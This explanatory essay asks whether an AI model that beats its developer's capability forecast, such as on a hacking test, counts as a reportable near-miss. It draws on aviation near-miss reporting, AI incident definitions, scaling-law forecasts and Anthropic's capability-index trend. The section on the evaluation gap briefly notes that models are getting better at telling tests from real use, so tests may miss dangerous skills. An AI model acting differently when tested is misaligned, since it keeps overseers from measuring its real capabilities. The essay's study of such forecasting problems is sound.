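# Capability Surprises in AI Labs: Should a Model That Exceeds Its Developer's Forecast Be Reported as a Near-Miss?

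## Near-misses, model testing and safeguards: the background

Companies that build advanced AI models forecast what a new model will be able to do before they test it, and they choose its safeguards partly based on that forecast. Sometimes the forecast is too low. Suppose a lab expects its next model to score 40% on a test of hacking skill, so it prepares modest limits on who may use the model and light monitoring of what they do with it. The model then scores 75%. Many people at the lab would call this a good result. Does the lab have anything to report if nobody has misused the model and no outside computer has been broken into?

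Aviation, nuclear power and other industries with rare but deadly accidents keep records of events that went wrong but hurt nobody, usually called near-misses. Whether the 75% score is one depends on what the word means and on how a lab uses test scores to choose safeguards. Whether a lab should report it also depends on what "report" means, because people use the word for at least three different acts.

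### Accidents, near-misses and precursors

An accident is easy to identify because it leaves damage behind. The eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an aircraft accident as an event in which anyone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time everyone has left the aircraft.

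A near-miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, because of chance or because a remaining safeguard held. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop of safety specialists from several industries, describes it as an almost complete progression of events, in which one more event would have resulted in an accident. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, defines "near accidents" a little more loosely, as events that caused no damage or injury but could have caused harm under slightly different circumstances.

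Precursor, the wider term, means a condition or event that makes a later accident more likely, whether or not harm was close. The workshop's main report, the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), compares precursors to building blocks of accidents and includes equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as earthquakes. A worn valve is a precursor. If the valve sticks open during operation and an operator notices in time, that is a near-miss, which the Academy's note on definitions treats as a particularly severe kind of precursor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, uses "precursor" only for events above a set level of severity.

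In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a near-miss while approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington. Air traffic control cleared the flight for the approach, and the crew took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. They landed safely, but later realized they had been at 1,800 feet far too early, some 25 nautical miles from the airport, and told their airline. On December 1, the crew of TWA Flight 514 interpreted the same kind of clearance the same way on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet where the minimum was 3,400 and flew into Mount Weather, Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, wider knowledge of the United incident might have prevented the crash.

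The United flight caused no harm, but it involved the same misunderstanding that the crash investigators later identified. The basic argument for collecting near-misses is that they can reveal such problems before they cause an accident. Near-misses happen more often than accidents, so an organisation that has never had a major accident can still learn how one might begin. They are also easier to study because, as the National Academy of Engineering points out, the equipment is usually intact and the people involved are alive and often more willing to talk. Counting near-misses consistently can show whether a system is getting safer or more dangerous years before accident statistics could.

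The evidence that near-miss programmes are cost-effective is weaker than their popularity suggests. The Academy's committee firmly believed that they can be, but knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit analysis. Near-misses are also ambiguous, because they show both that something went wrong and that the system coped, and people tend to settle on the more reassuring interpretation. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam had come off and struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs, and NASA's engineers and managers increasingly regarded the strikes as normal.

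### Incidents and hazards in AI

The AI field has its own terms for this, which do not exactly match the older ones. The most widely discussed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether harm actually occurs. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to these harms.

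Perset and Aranda count near-misses as hazards. They say hazards can exist at any stage of an AI system's life, including design and training, so a model can create one before it goes on sale. Under these definitions, the 75% score is clearly not an AI incident, but it could be a hazard if someone can describe a plausible way for the unexpected skill to lead to harm.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both harm events and near-misses. It places hazards (conditions inside a system) and "situations" (in which a hazard meets an outside environment) below incidents. A near-miss is therefore an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but a hazard under the OECD's. Legislation has not settled the difference. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that California and New York define a "critical safety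 incident" but not an "incident".

### How labs make, test and guard a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence of training stages that give a model its abilities. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a narrower set of examples to improve it at particular kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly.

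Developers alternate between this later training and testing until they are satisfied. They then connect the model to other software, such as a web browser or a program that lets it carry out long tasks in steps. The company may have its own staff use the model before releasing it to customers or the public, and may keep updating it after release. Outsiders know very little about systems in internal use. The timing matters a good deal for the lab with the surprising score, which may have run the hacking test before anyone had access to the model, or after its staff had spent a month using it under protections meant for a weaker one.

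The hacking test is an example of a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do in some field. Evaluations range from automated question sets, which are quick, to studies in which experts spend weeks probing the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of leading AI developers, describes three common ways of using them:

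- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for one specific skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm.
- A threat simulation has people work through a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measures the difference.

Developers choose tests and safeguards partly based on what they expect the model to be able to do. A forecast that is too low can therefore lead a lab to prepare weak safeguards and to pick a test too light to reveal the mistake.

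The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Tests often overstate a model's abilities, but they could also miss a dangerous skill, because models have become better at telling a test from real use.

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model might score 40% on a set of hacking problems with one attempt at each and no tools, but 75% with a code editor, many attempts and more time. A model trained to decline hacking requests can also fail a hacking test that it has the skill to pass. The aim of elicitation in safety testing is to avoid underestimating the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR,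 found a commitment of this kind in seven of the twelve company policies published by December 2025.

A capability threshold links the score to the safeguards. It is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger protection. Nine of the twelve policies had such thresholds. A typical one is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. The developer writes the threshold down in advance, runs evaluations, and judges whether the model has reached it or is getting close. If so, the policy calls for tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and for measures against misuse once people can use the model. Most of the policies also commit the company to holding back deployment if those protections are not ready.

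Most companies state their thresholds in words, so a test score is only evidence of whether a model has reached one, and someone has to decide what score is high enough. If the lab in the example had chosen 60%, its forecast of 40% would have put the model well below that score, but the actual result would be above it and the safeguards in place would be inadequate. If the lab had chosen 85%, the forecast would have been just as wrong, but the safeguards would still have been adequate. People disagree about whether this difference should determine how a lab classifies the event.

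### Three meanings of "reportable"

Reporting an event can mean that a lab *logs* it in an internal record for its own staff. It can also mean that the lab *shares* it with other developers, directly or through an industry body, or *notifies* a public authority, whether or not a law requires it to. An argument for logging does not necessarily support notifying, and people who disagree about "reporting" may have different acts in mind.

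United Airlines logged the incident well in 1974. Its crew used the company's new internal reporting programme, and the airline investigated and sent a notice to all its pilots. It also talked to the Dulles control tower about how controllers would handle that approach. But it decided it did not need to take the matter to the FAA, and, as the National Academy of Engineering records, there was no established way to tell other airlines. The TWA crew never heard about it. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme run by NASA that circulates lessons across the industry. The FAA is not allowed to use the scheme's reports for enforcement.

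American nuclear plants do all three. According to Tamuz, they report events that meet a legal definition to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They keep events that fall short of it in their own records, though an industry institute encourages managers to share them through a closed network. The weak point is the definition, which can exclude dangerous events. Tamuz describes two aircraft that came dangerously close over New York's La Guardia Airport. Controllers did not report this because it did not technically count as an "operational error".

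Anyone writing a reporting rule for AI will have the same difficulty setting the threshold. The National Academy of Engineering warns that a high or very precise threshold tends to miss unanticipated events, especially in a young technology, while a low one buries useful reports under false alarms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen risks but narrow enough to be workable.

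Logging, sharing and notifying also tend to serve different purposes. Wei and Heim separate learning from accountability and find that systems built for both are rare, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. Logging and sharing mostly help people learn. A duty to notify can too, but a regulator may also use it to hold a company responsible. Even a private log carries some risk, because courts in the United States can often obtain such records after an accident. The National Academy of Engineering observes that some organisations prefer to pass warnings on by word of mouth for this reason.

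For AI, reporting channels beyond a company's own log are still patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses. In most of the others, a lab that wanted to report its 75% would probably have to work out for itself whom to contact.

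## What counts as an internal forecast

Whether the 75% score was a surprise depends on what the lab wrote down before the test. An internal forecast is a developer's dated prediction, made before testing, of what a model will be able to do. The 40% prediction in the example qualifies. A manager's remark that the model should be "much better at security work" doesn't, because almost any score would fit it. A number someone wrote down after seeing the results doesn't qualify either.

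### Four ways to make one

Before training a large model, a lab can forecast its performance by training several smaller ones in the same way, measuring how performance changes with the amount of computation, and extending the curve to the amount planned for the large model. This works best for quantities that change smoothly with size.

A developer can instead plot the scores of earlier models against their release dates and extend a trend line to the next model. Anthropic does this with AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. This method needs no new experiments, but it assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace.

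The lab can also ask its own staff or hired forecasters. Ten of them might each give a range that they are 90% sure will contain the hacking score, and the lab could combine the ranges. People can take account of things that no curve includes, such as a new training method that seems to be working unusually well. But nobody else can rerun their reasoning, so the lab can judge their accuracy only by comparing their forecasts with the results over time.

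Finally, a developer can predict whether a model will stay below a capability threshold. This is a yes-or-no forecast, and many statements that resemble it are not forecasts. In the system card (the safety document published with a model) for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of three risk areas. This is a finding because the tests came first. A "pre-frontier" safety framework on METR's website commits the developer to fitting scaling laws that forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed its thresholds. If the developer then plans a run with half that much compute, its claim that the model will stay below the threshold is a forecast, and others can inspect the curve behind it.

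### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides an example of extrapolation. A training run as large as GPT-4's leaves little room for trial and error, so OpenAI wanted to predict its results from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

One prediction concerned loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI fitted this formula to the small models' results:

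$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here C is the compute used in training and L(C) is the final loss. The constants a, b and c come from the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and a sets the size of that term. The constant c is the "irreducible" loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is never fully predictable. OpenAI put GPT-4's compute into the formula to predict its final loss. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and measured the actual loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate.

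Loss is hard to interpret, so OpenAI also predicted something closer to a skill: the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. The formula was

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where P is a set of problems, the E takes the average over them, and α and k are positive constants. The minus sign is there because the logarithm of a fraction is negative. To see how it works, take some invented numbers. Suppose a small model solves each problem in 10% of its attempts, which makes the left side about 2.3. If k is 0.1, a thousand times more compute halves that to about 1.15, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 32%.

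*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar formula. A model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its chance of getting the whole program right is roughly the product of its chances of getting each token right. If the loss on each token falls along a power law, the logarithm of the pass rate does too. The derivation assumes that a strong enough model would get every token right and that models improve on all tokens at the same rate, but neither has to be true.

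OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions of GPT-4's scores before training finished, using only information from before training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored lower than predicted.

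The 15 missing problems matter more for safety than that miss. The method works only if small models sometimes solve a problem, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. Dangerous skills are often ones that earlier models lack.

The report also gives an example of a trend that did not continue. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. On one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline in performance.

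OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field.

### Advance predictions since 2023

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable set of predictions for any later model. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists forecasting among the purposes of the company's first safety framework, from December 2023. But the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says only that AI systems "will soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, with no date or score to check. Other companies publish scaling curves for different reasons. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* uses one to estimate the resources a competitor's training method would need to match Magic's own model.

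The clearest public forecasts come from Marin, a project at the organisation Open Athena that trains models in the open. Its Delphi suite is a family of models of increasing size, built to test scaling laws. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's information page for one of those models, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest Delphi run, using 300 times less compute than the run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The model's loss was slightly lower, by less than 1% according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026).

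Marin then did the same for a much larger model, with 535 billion parameters. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. In early September, a couple of weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was matching the team's predictions. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that this stage of training ended on November 5. Its chart of the run marks an update to the mix of training data along the way, which is relevant to scoring the forecast.

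So a lab can publish a forecast before a large run and let outsiders check it. But Marin's headline predictions are about loss or a closely related measure, and a safety team can't tell from a loss of 2.252 whether a model can break into a computer.

### Predicting skills

Skills are harder to predict than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains, for example, that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how much probability it gives to the specific wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one. A skill can also seem absent in every small model and then appear in a larger one, which researchers call emergence. If the small models all score at the level of guessing, extrapolating from their scores won't predict the skill.

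Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial way around this. They noticed that if you fine-tune weak models on a task, the skill appears at an earlier stage than it otherwise would, and that more examples bring it forward further. They described a model's score with a line that stays flat and then bends upwards:

$$\text{Perf} = A \cdot \max(E - L, 0) + B$$

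L is the model's loss after pretraining, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is how steeply performance rises after the bend. E is the loss at which the skill appears, and it depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

$$E(D) = k \cdot \log(D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The constants k, α and C here are unrelated to those in the GPT-4 formulas. Snell and colleagues fitted all the parameters to fine-tuned models. They then predicted when the skill would appear without fine-tuning by reducing D to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

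They tested this on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They fitted the curves using only copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, and almost all of these copies did no better than guessing. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the error was below 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) on all four tasks. When they removed the stronger copies to see how early the method would still have worked, it could predict the performance of models with up to 4.3 times more compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on the other two. They note that this is far less than the 1,000 times in the GPT-4 report, although OpenAI was predicting skills that its small models already had.

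An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues predicted when models in Meta's LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which the largest of them, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.16%. They predicted that this would happen at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range from roughly 250 to 500 billion. Going from 70 to 325 billion parameters made a difference of only about 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 could change the predicted size by a factor of two or more. Nobody could check the prediction, because Meta had no larger LLaMA 2 model, but it's still a good example of a forecast with a range. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one task may help less when a model has to combine many skills, as an AI agent does. This warning is relevant to hacking, which requires many skills.

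Delphi instead forecasts scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval in two steps. Marin first predicts a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and then converts it into a test score using a curve fitted to other organisations' models. According to the project's page, small models' test scores can stay near chance while the probabilities they give to correct answers steadily improve.

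More recent papers disagree about how far such predictions can be trusted. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted directly from the training budget, without first predicting loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) is more pessimistic, citing findings that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably and that models with nearly the same loss can perform quite differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that training after pretraining often brings out hidden abilities, so models that used similar amounts of compute can perform very differently.

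*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict a model's accuracy. The network is trained on the histories of many public models. Given a new model's accuracy so far and detailed losses, it predicts how the accuracy will develop. Across 66 tasks the average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and the method also worked on families of models it had not seen. But it needs early results from the model in question, and an average over 66 tasks can hide a large miss on one that matters for safety, such as hacking.

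Reported errors also depend on how closely the new model resembles earlier ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested methods for predicting the course of a training run. One of the simplest, which looks up the most similar past runs, scored 0.85 (higher is better) when it had data from other runs in the same batch of experiments. Its score fell to 0.57 without those runs and to 0.38 without any runs from the same source. A lab could therefore build an excellent record on small variations of one model and still be badly wrong about the first model it trains in a new way, which is probably when it most needs the forecast.

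### Forecasts and precautionary assumptions

In December 2025, OpenAI made a statement that many people would take for a forecast. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden piece of text to find, had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory" and was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of hacking skill.

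The part about the trajectory is a loose forecast. A straight line through those two scores would reach an impossible 125% by February, so OpenAI must have meant some other kind of curve, which the post does not specify. The part about "High" is a precautionary assumption. OpenAI says how it will prepare but not how likely it thinks the outcome is. Journalists read it both ways. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* treated it as a statement about what was likely, while noting that OpenAI had not said when to expect the first such model. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short item for Bloomberg, wrote that the company was "assuming" it.

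Results can't prove a planning assumption wrong the way they can a forecast. OpenAI said only that its next model could reach High, so it wasn't wrong if the model falls short, and it has already planned for the model getting there. Suppose the lab in the running example had expected 40% but prepared its safeguards for 80%. The actual result of 75% would then be a large forecasting error, even though the safeguards were adequate. If the lab recorded only the 80%, it would lose the evidence that its forecasters were wrong.

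A model can still exceed the level the lab assumed. OpenAI's assumption held at first. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical", the level above High, for an upcoming model called Astra. The difference matters because the framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, but for a Critical one even during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, says that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold.

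Astra clearly went beyond what OpenAI had publicly said it was planning for. But without a dated probability that Astra would reach Critical, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's forecasters had thought this unlikely or had half expected it.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A usable entry in the example lab's log might read: "March 3, before any testing. We are 90% confident that the model will score between 25% and 55% on version 2 of our hacking test, with ten attempts per problem, a code editor and no internet access." A score of 75% under the same conditions would be an exceedance, meaning a result above the top of the prediction interval. If any part of the entry were missing, people could argue about whether the forecast had failed.

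A forecast's date shows how much the forecaster could have known. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training. A forecast made at that point is still useful for planning, but it is easier to get right than one made before the run, and a log should keep the two separate.

A forecast needs to define its quantity precisely enough that two people would score it the same way. "High" may not meet this standard. The 2025 framework defines it for cybersecurity as removing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The December post describes it as developing working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws in "well-defended" systems, or giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A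 model could arguably meet one description and not the other. A score on a fixed version of a test avoids that problem, though someone still has to argue that the test is relevant to real attacks.

The entry should include the elicitation method because extra attempts and better tools could account for the whole jump from 40% to 75%. The lab could check this by rerunning the model under the conditions assumed in the forecast.

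A forecast needs a range or probability so that readers can tell an ordinary miss from a surprise. Marin's 129-billion-parameter model beat its predicted loss by less than 1%, but without a range, readers can't tell whether a gap that size is routine or several times the team's usual error. A forecast about whether a model will reach a threshold needs a probability for the same reason. "We think there is a 5% chance that this model reaches High" can count against a forecaster if models given those odds keep reaching it, whereas "we don't expect it to" is compatible with nearly any record.

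Someone also has to keep the entries from changing afterwards. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during pretraining, shows one way. The researchers committed every metric, threshold and prediction to version control, which records each change to a file, before the relevant data existed or anyone had read it. They added later changes as dated amendments and published the whole record, including a failed prediction from the pilot. They scored each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never converted an unscoreable one into a pass or a failure. A lab would need that third category whenever a test broke or the conditions changed. It would also need to define the category in advance, or embarrassing misses could be labelled unscoreable.

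## How a surprise differs from an ordinary result

The example lab was 90% confident that its model would score between 25% and 55% on the hacking test, and the model scored 75%, so the forecast clearly failed. But the lab will make many forecasts, some about scores and some about thresholds. To compare its misses, it needs to measure how far each result was from its forecast.

### Three measures of surprise

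The easiest check is whether the result was an exceedance, which it was, because 75% is above 55%. This check needs no statistics, but a score of 56% counts the same as 75%, and a forecaster can avoid exceedances by giving very wide ranges.

The standardised error compares the size of a miss with how unsure the forecaster was:

$$z = \frac{\text{result} - \text{forecast}}{\text{forecast uncertainty}}$$

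The uncertainty is usually a standard deviation. If the lab's forecast is a bell curve centred on 40%, its 90% range extends 15 points, or 1.645 standard deviations, to each side. One standard deviation is therefore about 9.1 points, and a 35-point miss has a standardised error of 35/9.1, or 3.8. A score of 56% would have given 1.8. Under a bell curve, the chance of a result at least 3.8 standard deviations above the forecast is less than 1 in 10,000. Real forecasts miss that badly far more often, so the lab can use the standardised error to rank its misses but shouldn't rely on the bell curve's probability.

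Surprisal starts from the probability p that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$S = -\log_2 p$$

Surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1% has 6.6 bits. This measure suits yes-or-no forecasts, which have no range for a result to exceed. If the lab gave its model a 5% chance of reaching a threshold and the model reached it, the surprisal is 4.3 bits.

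For a test score, the forecaster has to divide the possible results into bands and give each one a probability. A forecaster with no idea what to expect might give 5% to each of 20 equal bands. Every result would then have a surprisal of 4.3 bits, though none would surprise her. The lab should therefore compare a result's surprisal with the average that the forecast implied. For her forecast, that average is also 4.3 bits. For a forecast that gives 5% to results below a range, 90% to results inside it and 5% to results above it, the average is only about 0.6 bits, so a result with a surprisal of 4.3 bits is unusual.

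### Large gains, sudden gains and thresholds

None of these measures uses the previous model's score. A lab can forecast a large gain over an older model. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model produced 99 complete exploits, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had produced 2. But Mythos 5, from Anthropic's more powerful Mythos line, had already produced 132. Anyone who expected Opus 5 to come close to Mythos 5 would have forecast most of the gain.

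A sudden gain is one that comes after little or no visible progress. Snell and colleagues' formula predicts when this will happen. If the prediction is right, the gain is sudden but still happens when expected.

A threshold is a level that someone chose in advance, and a lab can expect its model to cross it. Anthropic has a suite of automated research tasks with thresholds based on how long a skilled person would need to do equally well. Claude Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour threshold on two of the three tasks that had one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model called the near-exhaustion of this suite "the expected outcome for a model at this capability level". A result can also be very surprising without crossing a threshold. If a lab forecasts a score of 10%, give or take 2 points, and its model scores 20%, the forecasters have a large error to explain even if the lab's threshold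 is 60%.

### The bend in Anthropic's trend

The same system card contains the best-documented case of a model performing above its developer's own trend. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking skills. The card introduced AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

AECI treats models and benchmarks much as an exam board treats pupils and questions. The method, item response theory, estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, both on the same scale. A common version of the formula is

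$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, so a model can have an AECI without having taken every test. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from the public data of the research group Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders can copy the method but can't recalculate the numbers. The public index isn't a substitute, because its scale is different: Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives that model a score of 157, about three points above its AECI.

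To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted the scores of record-setting models against time. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier slope. A ratio of 1 would mean the pace had not changed.

The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one depended heavily on where the second line began. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher ratio is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because the later line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and so depends almost entirely on a single new score.

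That single score was also unusually uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and a test on which a model gets nearly everything right can't measure how much more capable it is. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The ratio stayed relatively stable when Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models. Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release date, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

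The recalculation is useful, but it doesn't turn the trend into a forecast. Anthropic introduced the trend as a yardstick with Mythos Preview, the same model that departed from it, and published no dated prediction of that model's AECI. Some evidence suggests the company expected a strong model. Because of early signs during training, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. Mythos Preview was clearly above the earlier trend, but it is unknown whether it exceeded what Anthropic's staff predicted.

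### Why Anthropic did not credit AI with the bend

The distance between a result and a trend does not show what caused the difference. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, so the company had to consider whether its own models had caused the bend in the trend. It gave four reasons for concluding that they had not.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made those gains without significant help from AI. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic acknowledged that it is the hardest to support publicly because the details are commercially sensitive. External reviewers received more information.

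Its next argument was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building that model, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models. This is true, but it rules out a contribution only from Mythos Preview and leaves open whether the earlier models helped.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who reported on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by about 30%. The conclusion depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output,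 and Anthropic did not give its estimate of that.

Finally, several major research contributions that Mythos Preview was initially said to have made on its own looked smaller when Anthropic followed up. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had followed up only positive claims, which biases the comparison.

### How far above the trend?

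Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, it compared both models with a line fitted to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, a distance Anthropic considered within the normal error. At that slope, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 about one month.

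Converting 5.8 points into a standardised error is harder. In a later system card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. That makes the standardised error 3.4. If errors followed a bell curve, such a result would occur about once in 3,000 tries.

But an uncertainty of 1.7 points is probably too small. Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples share most of their benchmarks, so they vary less than new sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread would be about half the true standard error. Doubling the uncertainty to 3.4 points lowers the standardised error to 1.7, which a bell curve would produce about once in 22 tries. The line is also uncertain, since it was fitted to only eight models, and accounting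 for that would lower the standardised error further. The same 5.8 points can therefore look astonishing or merely unusual depending on how the uncertainty is estimated, which few readers of a system card would notice.

The table combines figures from later Anthropic system cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Evaluations used | Compared with the trend before Mythos Preview |
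|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | – | 11 | On it |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | 11 | On it |
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | – | Above |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 | Above |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 | Above |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 46 | Above |

The scores are only roughly comparable because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models, which shifts earlier scores slightly. For example, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on the smaller set of 11 evaluations used for Opus 4.8.

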